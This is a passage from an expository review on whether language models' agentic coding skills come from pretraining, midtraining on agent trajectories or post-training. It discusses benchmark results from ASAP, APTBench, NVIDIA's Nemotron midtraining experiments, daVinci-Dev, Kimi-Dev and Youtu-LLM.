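Here q is the task, each a is an action, and each o is the observation that followed it. Different documents can improve different factors, so no single document has to contain a whole solution. In the sales example, a Python tutorial could teach the model to begin by running the tests, a Stack Overflow page could teach it that "1,204.50" fails to convert because of the comma, and a shell manual could teach it the command that replaces a line.

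This account also predicts where pretraining should fall short. Small errors accumulate over a long task, and the later steps follow a history unlike most documents the model was trained on. Documents also rarely show some choices, particularly what to do after one's own fix has failed, because people mostly publish the fix that worked. Finally, Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions suggests that having all the component skills may not be enough to solve tasks that combine them.

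NVIDIA's results are consistent with this. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining a model on natural software records, without any trajectories, raised its SWE-bench Verified score after full fine-tuning by less than one percentage point. However, all the models they compared learned from trajectories during fine-tuning, which may have hidden some of what the model learned from the natural records.

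### Why the first claim is ageing

The claim that pretraining data lack agent records describes an earlier corpus. Developers have since produced many trajectories and published some of them. Xu and colleagues took 50,000 examples from each of two open tool-use collections to compare with their own data. NVIDIA's midtraining mixture drew on more than a million trajectories, totaling about 39 billion tokens. The company's wider collection has since grown to about 90 billion tokens, almost nine times the size of the Stack Overflow portion of StarCoder 2's data. Published trajectories can end up in later web crawls, but Xu and colleagues counted procedures in their audit and gave no figure for trajectories.

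Text written by language models is also entering pretraining directly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two recent models, describes about 2.8 trillion tokens of machine-generated text in Indian languages, three times the size of StarCoder 2's training set. NVIDIA used only a small part of this text and plans to release all of it. Most of it is translated from English documents, so it adds few if any records of agents at work, but it shows how quickly synthetic text can outgrow natural sources. Kandpal and colleagues, who assembled their corpus in late 2024, avoided machine-generated text for legal reasons.

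Pretraining data can also include material made for fine-tuning. StarCoder 2's mixture contained the training sets of several maths and programming benchmarks, with solutions. Kandpal and colleagues included datasets designed for tasks such as question answering, then trained a small model without them to measure their effect. Scores dropped notably on only one benchmark, a test of common sense. This suggests the datasets had a modest effect on general ability, though none of the benchmarks tested agentic skills.

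The label "base model" doesn't reflect these differences. To pretrain Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA took an existing base model and trained it on 1 trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger one. It trained the model further on Indian languages and long documents, and then on 65 billion tokens of agentic midtraining data. If trajectories made up a tenth of that stage, as in Singhal and colleagues' mixture, the model was trained on about 6.5 billion trajectory tokens before any post-training. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning skipped the agentic stage, so the "base" versions of two models in the same family can differ greatly in how much agentic data they were trained on.

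A base model that completes an agentic task may therefore have learned to do so from ordinary web text, from trajectories or from a larger model. Telling which requires the model's training history. Kandpal and colleagues' two Comma models are unusually well suited to testing this, because their training data are public and exclude known machine-written text. However, they have only 7 billion parameters and were trained on at most 2 trillion tokens, so if they failed a task, the cause might be their limited capability rather than the kind of data they were trained on.

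## What base models can do before post-training

The third step in the argument that post-training teaches agentic skills is that base models lack them. The most direct test is to give a base model tasks in an ordinary scaffold, and most base models fail it outright. *Before They Can Solve* reports this test on SWE-bench Verified for six base models given only the task description. Five of them solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%.

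A model may score zero because it cannot work out how to repair a program, or only because it cannot issue commands in a form the scaffold recognises. Tests designed for base models suggest that incorrectly formatted commands cause many of these failures. They also show that recent base models can complete whole tasks, though unreliably.

### Why ordinary agent tests understate base models

A scaffold usually separates the turns of a session with fixed markers and accepts tool calls only in a set format. Post-training teaches models these conventions. Without post-training, a model may continue an agent's session as if it were a transcript of someone else's work.

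NVIDIA's *Before They Can Solve* tested a base model by converting sessions to labelled plain text and prompting the model for the next tool call. In 47.9% of its outputs the model wrote prose instead, and more than half of those outputs contained a made-up tool result or user message. That is a reasonable way to continue a transcript, but a scaffold can't run it as a command. When the researchers wrote the first few characters of the tool call and let the model finish it, the share of outputs with a readable action rose from 27% to 50% on eight tasks, and the share that edited the repository rose from 10% to 27%. The weights had not changed, so the model could already write those edits.

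### Testing parts of a task

One way around the problem is to replace the session with questions, as *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) does with 3,727 questions about software made from records of successful work. Some give the first steps of a session, and the model must produce the exact next command. Others are multiple-choice, such as picking a remedy for an installation error or using a bug report to pick the faulty passage in a file.

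Results varied greatly by type of question. The base version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, picked the intended remedy for 85.7% of installation errors, but none of the fourteen base models picked the faulty passage more than 33.6% of the time. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored zero at predicting the next command in bug-fixing sessions, yet the same model later fixed real bugs when it could run commands, so testing a base model with questions can also understate its abilities.

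They can also fail to test the skill they appear to test. In an automated audit of 1,682 of these questions, *Before They Can Solve* found that 43.2% did not have a single correct answer matching the intended one. Among questions about installation errors, the figure was 90.5%. One question asked how the developers had processed a dataset, and the intended answer was to reinstall a software package. Kimi K2's 85.7% is therefore poor evidence that the model can debug.

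Scores on those flawed questions still predicted which models would do well after post-training. Across ten base models, their correlation with later SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.87. Stronger models probably do better on almost any set of questions, including flawed ones. *PACE* (2026) supports this explanation, since it used 100 questions that involved no agentic work to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, with an average error of 3.8 percentage points. Such tests can help a developer choose a base model, but they don't show what it can already do.

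In a stricter test, the model has to write something that the task's own tests can check. NVIDIA's researchers took successful attempts by strong post-trained agents and found the first edit in each after which the tests passed. They gave base models everything before that edit, added a line to tell them that the investigation was complete and ask for an edit, and allowed three steps. In the sales example, the model would see the failed test and the lines around the fault, and have to write the command that removes the comma.

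Two base models that had solved no whole tasks could evidently write many correct fixes once another agent had investigated the problem. On 98 such SWE-bench problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base completed 68.4% at least once in eight attempts, and the base version of Nemotron Ultra completed 58.2%. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, DeepSeek completed 37.5% and Nemotron 12.5%. Base models were weaker at recognising a correct fix. Given four candidate edits for SWE-bench problems, of which one passed the tests, ten base models chose correctly between 34% and 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

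The tasks behind these results do not require most of what makes the work agentic, such as finding the right file, deciding when the model has enough information and recovering from its mistakes over a long session.

### Running whole tasks as one long document

Qin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on APTBench, later built ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), a test that covers the whole session. It presents each task as a document for the model to continue, without changing the model's weights.

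The document looks like an annotated shell log. A Markdown heading introduces the model's reasoning, and separate pairs of XML tags enclose its command and the output. The model writes its reasoning and one command, then stops. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the document and lets the model continue. This repeats for up to 30 steps.

ASAP also helps the model by starting each document with three steps from another model's attempt at the same task. These steps come from post-trained models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. They show the format and may list the repository's files or open a relevant one, but Qin and colleagues checked that they did not reveal the fix. In longer openings, parts of the correct patch began to appear. Every base model receives the same opening for a given task.

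The other form of help is a short hint after either of two failures. If the model submits its work before editing any source file, ASAP rejects the submission with a reminder that at least one file needs an edit. If the model repeats an action, ASAP suggests a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the attempt.

Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each task. The SWE-bench results below come from a scaffold called SWE-agent.

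| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@8 | Tasks solved in all eight attempts (of 500) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 23.0% | 0 | 12.50% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 24.2% | 0 | 13.76% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.4% | 4 | 16.01% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.6% | 16 | 19.80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 56.2% | 67 | 26.69% |
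| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.4% | 82 | 25.84% |

Every model solved some tasks, so step 3 is false for these models unless having a skill means using it reliably. The Gemma model solved almost a quarter of the tasks at least once but none all eight times. Even MiMo-V2.5 solved about 297 tasks at least once but only 82 every time.

If RL sampled eight attempts per task with ASAP's format and help, the weakest model would therefore have at least one success to learn from on 23% of the tasks, and the strongest on 59%.

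The exact scores depend on the scaffold. With OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.85% to 32.95%, while Gemma fell from 7.12% to 4.67%. The broad ranking stayed the same, with the same two models leading on both software benchmarks and on BrowseComp-Plus, whose research questions require repeated searching. The six models answered between 14.64% and 29.44% of its questions correctly in a single attempt.

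### How much the format matters

Qin and colleagues tested how much the document's layout matters by running two of the models on 100 SWE-bench tasks, with three attempts per task, in four formats that differed only in notation.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown with XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

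Many scaffolds use JSON for tool calls, a strict notation for structured data in which one misplaced bracket can make a whole message unreadable. The Qwen model solved more than seven times as many tasks as it did with JSON when it could write its reasoning as ordinary text and had to mark off only the commands. With 100 tasks, the gap between XML alone and the mixture might be partly chance, but the gap between JSON and the other formats is too large to be explained by chance.

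A low score in a strict format is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks a skill. ASAP's scores may still be too low, because the best of its four formats may not be the best possible one. If a developer tests a model in JSON before and after post-training, some of the improvement will come from learning to write JSON.

### One model at five stages of training

Qin and colleagues followed their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of training and found that format cannot explain everything. Their study also comes closest to answering whether a model needs trajectories before it can complete an agentic task.

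Stage 1 was general pretraining. Stage 2 used better-selected data, including question-answer pairs and instruction-following examples, and a lower learning rate. Neither stage included agent trajectories, and both used sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Stage 3 added trajectory-like data and extended the sequences to 32,000 tokens. Stages 4 and 5 continued with trajectories and extended the sequences to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

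At the end of stage 2, before its developers had trained it on any trajectories, the model solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt when given three opening steps to imitate. Ordinary pretraining appeared to be improving the relevant abilities even near its end. Over the last third of stage 1, the success rate rose by 2.23 percentage points, while the average score on conventional tests of knowledge, maths and code rose by only 0.25.

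Stage 2 mainly taught the model to use the interface. The share of turns that the scaffold could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. Even then, only 36.33% of the model's attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code, mostly because it struggled with the task itself rather than with issuing commands.

The model's behavior changed in stage 3, when it edited source files on its own in 42.86% of attempts and ran tests in 65.64%. The share of usable patches rose to 63.88%, and the success rate to 27.30%. The model also got stuck repeating commands less often. The success rate rose much less in later stages, to 29.95% after stage 4 and 30.65% after stage 5.

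Some of the 17-point jump could come from better handling of long text rather than from the trajectories, because the longer sequences arrived at the same time. ASAP lets a model write up to 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps and adds the machine's output, so many sessions would run past 8,000 tokens. To test the stage 2 model on such sessions, Qin and colleagues used YaRN, a technique that lets a model accept longer texts than it trained on. A model working outside its usual range may lose track of what it did earlier and repeat itself.

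The small gains in stages 4 and 5 suggest that length beyond 32,000 tokens mattered little, but the effect of the first extension is still unknown. Separating the effect of length from that of the trajectories would require another version of stage 3 with long documents but no trajectories.

The 10.15% may therefore be too low an estimate of what the earlier stages taught. It may also be too high, because the borrowed opening steps gave the model an example of agentic work. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of removing those steps on two released models, but not on this one.

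### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared how two of the base models and their post-trained versions behaved on SWE-bench Verified.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Made a valid source edit | 69.99% | 79.41% | 62.12% | 96.34% |
| Ran tests | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
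| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Submitted the work explicitly | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Left an empty patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |

The base models edited code and ran tests in most attempts, but they were much worse at using a failed test to decide what to change next, which is central to debugging. After a failure, they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time, and the post-trained versions did so about twice as often. Pretraining documents rarely show the choice of what to edit after a failed test.

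The comparison doesn't cleanly measure what post-training adds, because the base and post-trained models were run in different set-ups. The base models had ASAP's format, opening steps and hints, while the post-trained models used SWE-agent in its normal form. ASAP's help should raise the base models' scores and narrow the gap, though other differences could have the opposite effect. The post-trained Qwen model solved 49.40% here, but *Before They Can Solve* lists its publicly reported score as 69.2%, so this set-up may not have suited it.

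Part of MiMo's improvement came from leaving fewer patches empty. The base version solved 57.7% of the tasks for which it produced a patch. If it had produced patches as often as the post-trained version, with the same accuracy, its overall success rate would have been about 57%. By this rough calculation, fewer empty patches account for 19 of the 36 points gained, and better patches for the other 17. The true contribution of fewer empty patches is probably smaller, since a model is likely to leave patches empty more often on harder tasks.

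The Qwen model tended to act too readily, while MiMo tended to keep exploring. In an analysis of 100 tasks, only 43.6% of Qwen's non-empty patches were correct, compared with 63.3% of MiMo's. Qwen's failed patches were also larger and more often broke something that had worked. Post-training therefore had different problems to fix in each model.

None of this evidence fits the strict teaching position, which holds that these behaviours should be absent before post-training. When a behaviour rises from 30% to 60%, post-training seems to have made it more reliable rather than introduced it. But supporters of composition can argue that the base models could already edit and test, and often failed to combine the two.

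### Whether the help or earlier training explains the results

The borrowed opening steps are the most obvious reason to doubt these scores, because deciding where to look is part of solving a task. Qin and colleagues therefore tested two models on 100 tasks with fewer borrowed steps. In a single attempt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33% of the tasks with three borrowed steps and 24% with none. MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% with three and 28% with none. The steps clearly helped, but without them both models still reached about 70% of their three-step scores. Qwen's 24% is also close to the 20.2% that NVIDIA's researchers found for the same model in another scaffold.

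The choice of opening mattered less than its length. When Qin and colleagues replaced the openings with new ones from a single other model, scores changed by at most three percentage points.

There was no comparable test without the hints. A reminder to edit a file before submitting could have prevented some empty patches, but even with it, between a fifth and a third of the two strongest models' patches were empty.

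Fine-tuning offers another check on the ASAP scores, because a fine-tuned model can work in SWE-agent without ASAP. Qin and colleagues trained four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then solved 37.47%, only about three points more than with ASAP, which suggests that ASAP had not inflated its score by much. The two weakest models improved from about 7% to about 19%, so either ASAP had not brought out abilities that light training could, or the training taught them something new.

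Models may have memorized some SWE-bench solutions, because the tasks come from public projects whose real fixes may be in the pretraining data. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more detailed test, in which researchers give a model the task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, but none of the code, and check whether it can name the affected files, explain the repair or reproduce the patch.

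A base model that has memorized the patch for a task can solve it with little debugging. Memorization probably inflates the SWE-bench scores somewhat, but it is less likely to explain success on DeepSWE's new tasks or on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as hand-crafted. The models also rarely looked up answers online. Qin and colleagues audited 24,000 attempts and found signs of a search for the solution in 0.07% of them.

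The most serious objection is that these base models may already have been trained on agent trajectories. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes midtraining that includes large-scale synthetic agent trajectories. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model whose developers prepared 200 billion tokens of trajectories for the stages before post-training. The model's base version scored 37.9% on APTBench's software questions, compared with 25.1% for a Qwen3 model of similar size. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base was the exception in their test because it had already learned the format of agent sessions.

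The ASAP results fit this suspicion. Qwen3.5-9B solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks per attempt as the older and larger Qwen3-30B. A change in training data is a more likely explanation than size, although the developers may have changed many things besides trajectories.

If trajectories explain most of these scores, step 3 is still false for recent base models, but premise 2 could be true. The models would have learned the skills from records of agentic work that developers had moved to an earlier stage of training. The evidence against premise 2 is therefore much weaker than the success of six base models suggests. It rests mainly on the stage 2 checkpoint, which solved about one task in ten.

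### Which agentic skills the tests cover

Debugging has the best coverage because ASAP records what the model does after a test fails. Those records show that base models have some debugging skill but use it inconsistently.

Working in a constrained environment gets less attention. ASAP passes on up to 100,000 characters of output from each command, so a model rarely has to work from partial output. Terminal-Bench comes closer to testing this skill, since some of its tasks involve configuring a system or repairing a broken environment. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories of task, including debugging and security. Qin and colleagues report only an overall score, so a base model's 26.69% could come mostly from tasks with no unusual constraints. None of these studies removes a tool the model would normally use and measures whether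 it finds another way. The need for a hint about repeated actions suggests that many base models would struggle. Even with the hint, 3% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's attempts and 8% of MiMo-V2.5's on the 100-task subset ended in repetition.

Examining an unfamiliar system is the least tested of the three. In SWE-bench, a model explores a repository, but the projects are well known, the model can read the source code, and the borrowed steps may already include finding the right file. APTBench's questions about installing software use code from recent research papers, which a model is less likely to have seen, but the model chooses a plan based on a list of files and import statements and cannot run anything. A base model could do well on all these tests without ever guessing what an undocumented setting controls and then testing the guess, as the agent in the sales example did with "mode = 3".

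## What midtraining adds, and why it blurs the line

Several of the base models that can complete agentic tasks had probably trained on trajectories during midtraining. Trajectories record the steps taken to complete a task, and ordinary pretraining data mostly lacks such records. Experiments that add or remove trajectories and natural software records show how much each contributes, but they also make it harder to say which stage a skill comes from.

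### What goes into the mixture

Singhal and colleagues published NVIDIA's recipe in October 2026, including the amount of each ingredient and tests of several choices. The model trains on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens drawn from seven kinds of text.

| Source | Share of tokens | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | The submitted change, given the file tree, the existing code and any linked issue |
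| Whole repositories | 20.0% | Code that depends on files much earlier in the sequence |
| Replayed pretraining data | 20.0% | Ordinary documents, which help preserve general abilities |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | The agent's own turns, with tool responses masked |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | Text that continues over a long span |
| Commit histories | 3.0% | Matching edits to several files, or a file's final state after a series of changes |
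| Build and system logs | 1.2% | The next lines of a log |

NVIDIA kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files imported another file in the same repository (10% for Ruby), because many public repositories are collections of unrelated scripts. It then placed connected files next to each other, so a sales program would appear beside the module it imports to read prices.

The commit histories teach a model to keep track of a file through many edits, which agents need to do. In the LoCoDiff test, a model must reproduce a file's final contents from its full history. The base model reproduced none of the 198 files exactly, and after 500 billion tokens of midtraining it reproduced 26.8%. In a shorter comparison of 10 billion tokens, the score was 1.3% without commit histories and 29.8% when they made up half the mixture. A model can therefore learn this part of an agent's work from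 natural records alone.

The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds and covered software repair, terminal work, search and general tool use. NVIDIA removed any where the agent had found the published solution online or in the repository's history. It reserved its best trajectories for fine-tuning and put the rest into midtraining.

### Trajectories against natural records

In the key experiment, Singhal and colleagues midtrained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, once with the full mixture and once without the trajectories. They then gave both versions and the original model the same 100-billion-token fine-tuning. The table shows the results, including on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar repair tasks in other programming languages.

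| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Multilingual, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 44.9% |
| Natural data only | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 34.8% |
| Natural data and trajectories | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% | 43.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the trajectories account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained. The 0.8 points from natural data could easily be chance, since each result comes from a single training run and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may mean nothing. Terminal-Bench is noisier still. Natural data appears to lower pass@8 there by ten points, a difference of nine of the 89 tasks.

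Both midtrained versions used the same sequence length and number of tokens, so neither length nor token count can explain the difference between them. ASAP's stage study introduced trajectories and longer sequences together, so it couldn't separate their effects. This comparison helps separate them but doesn't settle the question, because NVIDIA's fine-tuning also used long sequences and could have hidden a benefit from training on them earlier.

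A longer run started from a version of the model that had already learned to handle long texts. It used 500 billion tokens of the full mixture, followed by the same fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 without midtraining | Pass@1 with midtraining | Pass@k without | Pass@k with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (k = 3) | 60.7% | 64.5% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (k = 3) | 55.8% | 62.8% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
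| SWE-bench Pro (k = 3) | 32.0% | 35.5% | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (k = 8) | 22.6% | 23.6% | 43.8% | 46.1% |

Most of the gain on Verified and on Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, came within the first 100 billion tokens. Scores on Multilingual kept improving to the end, while scores on Terminal-Bench peaked at 24.9% after 300 billion tokens and then slipped.

Singhal and colleagues take the higher pass@k scores as a sign that midtraining lets the model solve new tasks, not just solve the same ones more reliably, but three attempts per task are too few to show that. If midtraining raised the success rate on a task from 10% to 30%, pass@3 would rise from 27% to 66%, even though the model could already solve the task. Distinguishing a new ability from a more reliable one would take far more attempts per task.

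The midtrained model also used its context more efficiently. On SWE-bench Pro, the model without midtraining filled its 256,000-token context window and failed in 91 of 2,193 attempts, while the midtrained model did so 13 times.

### The larger model and unfamiliar scaffolds

The small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, was released without midtraining, so the 500-billion-token results come from a research run. Singhal and colleagues also midtrained an experimental version of the larger, 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super on 280 billion tokens, while the released version was midtrained on 65 billion.

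After full fine-tuning, the experimental version solved 15.7% of DeepSWE, compared with 11.7% for the same model without midtraining. That gain is about twice the usual variation between runs. On the other benchmarks, scores rose from 72.9% to 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 69.0% to 67.9% on Multilingual and from 53.9% to 51.8% on Pro. Midtraining thus helped most on the long tasks that the model found hardest and made little consistent difference on standard repairs.

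All of these SWE-bench scores come from OpenHands, the scaffold in which NVIDIA's models already did well. Midtraining made a much larger difference in other scaffolds. The next table shows the small model's scores on SWE-bench Verified in six scaffolds, after 100 billion tokens of midtraining and full fine-tuning.

| Scaffold | No midtraining | Natural data only | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
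| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% |
| Mean | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% |

Super showed the same pattern. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports Super's scores in five scaffolds other than OpenHands, after 65 billion tokens of midtraining and a short fine-tuning stage. Midtraining raised scores in all five, by an average of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

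Even without midtraining, the small model could repair almost 60% of the problems with OpenHands' tools, but only 42% with Codex's. It probably failed at many of the others because it used Codex's interface badly, not because it couldn't make the repairs. Midtraining closed most of the gap between the two sets of tools. Much of the average gain of 11.6 points therefore seems to come from making an existing ability usable with more sets of tools.

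Practice with the particular tools may explain some of this, since the midtraining trajectories included sessions in OpenHands, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. But scores also rose by 14.2 points in Pi and 6.7 in Hermes, which are not among the scaffolds NVIDIA lists for an early snapshot of the trajectories. The model may still have seen these tools, because some sessions in the snapshot have generic or unknown labels. If it had not, the gains are a modest sign that it learned something about adapting to new tools, which is close to the skill of working in a constrained environment. Training a version on trajectories from a single scaffold would have tested this, but NVIDIA did not do so.

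### Rebuilt workflows and real ones

*daVinci-Dev* rebuilt 68.6 billion tokens of workflows from pull requests. Of these, 41.9 billion came from Python projects and the rest from popular repositories in many languages. The workflows follow the order of an agent's session but contain no commands or machine responses.

To collect the replies, the researchers ran GLM-4.6, a post-trained model, on real repositories with working tests. They gave it up to four attempts per task and kept about 74,000 trajectories, or 3.1 billion tokens. Three quarters of the trajectories ended with failing tests. Developers usually discard failures before fine-tuning, but the researchers kept them in the midtraining data. These trajectories record errors and attempts to respond to them.

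The researchers then tested different combinations on Qwen2.5-72B, with either of two fine-tuning sets. The light set had 0.11 billion tokens of trajectories, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The heavier set had 0.7 billion tokens of GLM-4.6's successful attempts. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified, and a dash means no result was reported.

| Midtraining data | No fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning | Heavier fine-tuning |
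|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Rebuilt Python workflows | – | – | 56.5% |
| All rebuilt workflows | – | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Real trajectories | 47.1% | – | – |
| Real trajectories and rebuilt Python workflows | 54.8% | – | 57.8% |
| Real trajectories and all rebuilt workflows | – | – | 58.5% |

The rebuilt workflows added 8.4 points when light fine-tuning followed but only 1.6 when heavier fine-tuning did, and the Python portion alone added nothing. This helps explain why natural data did so little in NVIDIA's experiment, where even the short fine-tuning stage used 33 billion tokens, 300 times the size of the light set here. Natural records seem to help most when the model is later fine-tuned on few trajectories. A model that has imitated enough successful sessions has apparently learned much of what those records could have taught it, at least for tasks in a familiar scaffold.

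A model midtrained on real trajectories alone solved 47.1% of the tasks without fine-tuning. Adding the rebuilt Python workflows raised this to 54.8%, and a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.9%. The researchers think trajectories teach a model how to interact with an environment, while pull requests supply knowledge of code and a wider variety of edits. That fits the composition position well. However, the combined mixture contained about ten times as many tokens as the trajectories alone (46.4 billion against 4.5 billion), so some of the improvement may come from more training on code.

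### Practising the parts first

A model can also learn parts of an agent's work without running a session of its own. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-72B base model to fill two roles in a fixed procedure called Agentless. One role is to find the faulty file and write a repair, and the other is to write a test that exposes the fault. The procedure sets the order of the steps, so the model answers separate questions and never chooses what to do next.

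Training began with about 150 billion tokens of midtraining. A little under half came from pull requests and commits, and the rest was synthetic data, repeated four times, with examples of reasoning and agent interactions. The model then learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and finally went through RL that rewarded working repairs and tests. Yang and colleagues saved the model after each stage. To find which version was the best starting point for an agent, they fine-tuned each one, and the original base model, on between 0 and 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

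The version after RL needed 100 trajectories to match the best score the base model reached with all 5,016. With almost no trajectories, the midtrained version did worse than the later versions, but with 200 it roughly matched them. Midtraining therefore provided most of the benefit, and the reasoning and RL stages mainly helped the model adapt when data were very scarce.

These results suggest that practice on separate steps can greatly reduce the training needed to learn whole sessions, although the synthetic agent interactions in midtraining may account for part of the reduction. They provide less evidence about debugging. Yang and colleagues divided each attempt at the moment when the agent had finished its first repair but had not yet rerun the tests. Across 1,500 attempts, three at each of 500 tasks, the agent built from the base model had a correct repair at that point in 484, and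 the agent built from the RL version in 605. By the end of the session, these totals had risen by 94 and 113. The RL-based agent therefore had 140 more successes, 121 from better first repairs and 19 from what it did afterwards.

The second figure somewhat understates the improvement, because an agent that gets more first repairs right has fewer left to correct. The later gains rose from about 9% to 13% of the attempts without a correct first repair. Even so, training on parts of the task mainly improved performance on those parts.

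*Youtu-LLM* trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch, which gave control over its whole training history. It compared versions with and without agentic midtraining after the same post-training. Midtraining raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 12.4% to 17.7%, and pass@8 from 26.2% to 33.4%. The gap in percentage points widened with more attempts, whereas training that only made the model more consistent would tend to narrow it.

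The version with midtraining had trained on up to 340 billion additional tokens, about 60% of them from trajectories, so the comparison does not show how much the same amount of ordinary text would have helped. The score on one benchmark, which tests whether the model calls functions correctly, fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.0%.

### One trajectory, two labels

Suppose an agent repairs the sales program and a developer saves the session. If another model trains on that session before its developer declares the base model finished, the resulting skill counts as pretrained, but if it trains on the same session a week later, the same skill counts as post-trained.

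*daVinci-Dev* uses the same 18,500 successful GLM-4.6 trajectories in its midtraining data and as the whole of its heavier fine-tuning set. A model midtrained on these trajectories, along with the failed attempts and the Python workflows, solved 54.8% of the tasks without fine-tuning. A model that went straight from pretraining to fine-tuning on the successful trajectories solved 56.6%. If midtraining counts as part of pretraining, the first model's skills must be credited to pretraining and the second's to post-training, although both models learned by imitating the same successful trajectories.

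NVIDIA used its best trajectories for fine-tuning and the others for midtraining, so quality could determine which kind of training data a trajectory became. Both stages use next-token prediction and mask the tool responses, and NVIDIA wrote its midtraining trajectories in the same chat format that its post-trained models use. The learning rate doesn't consistently separate the stages either, since it was higher in midtraining than in fine-tuning for the small model and lower for the large one. Singhal and colleagues say that a mixture made up mostly of trajectories "would amount to a much longer SFT".

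Developers' terms do not settle where agentic skills come from. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes midtraining in its chapter on pretraining, and *Youtu-LLM* lists its trajectories as pretraining data. By those definitions, both models get agentic skills from pretraining, but that does not mean they learned the skills from ordinary human text. Both may have needed records of agents at work to learn them.

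The stage at which a model trains on trajectories could still matter. Singhal and colleagues kept trajectories to between 10% and 15% of the mixture partly because very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from RL, a problem they had seen in their own training. Moving some of the learning into midtraining lets fine-tuning stay short. They also cite a report on Cursor's programming model, Composer 2, which found that further pretraining on code improved results after RL.

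The paper's RL test ran for only 20 steps, starting from fully fine-tuned versions of the small model with and without midtraining. The midtrained version kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, but neither version improved noticeably on its starting score, so the test could not show whether midtraining increases the gains from RL.

In *daVinci-Dev*, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% when the trajectories were included in both midtraining and fine-tuning, compared with 56.5% when they were included only in fine-tuning. That small gain could come from repetition or from the failed attempts, which only the midtraining data contained. A proper test would train two models on the same trajectories the same number of times, one during midtraining and the other during fine-tuning. NVIDIA did not compare midtraining with an equal amount of extra fine-tuning. Until someone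 runs such a test, what a trajectory contains and who produced it are better guides to where a skill comes from than the name of the training stage.

### Where the first teachers got their skills

Most trajectories in these experiments came from post-trained models. The students in *daVinci-Dev* imitated GLM-4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the trajectories in NVIDIA's experimental fine-tuning set came from GLM-5.2. If a base model learned to debug by imitating such sessions, the skill did not begin with its own pretraining, and tracing it further back requires knowing how the teacher learned it. The teacher may also have learned from another model, since GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.2, was midtrained on synthetic trajectories.

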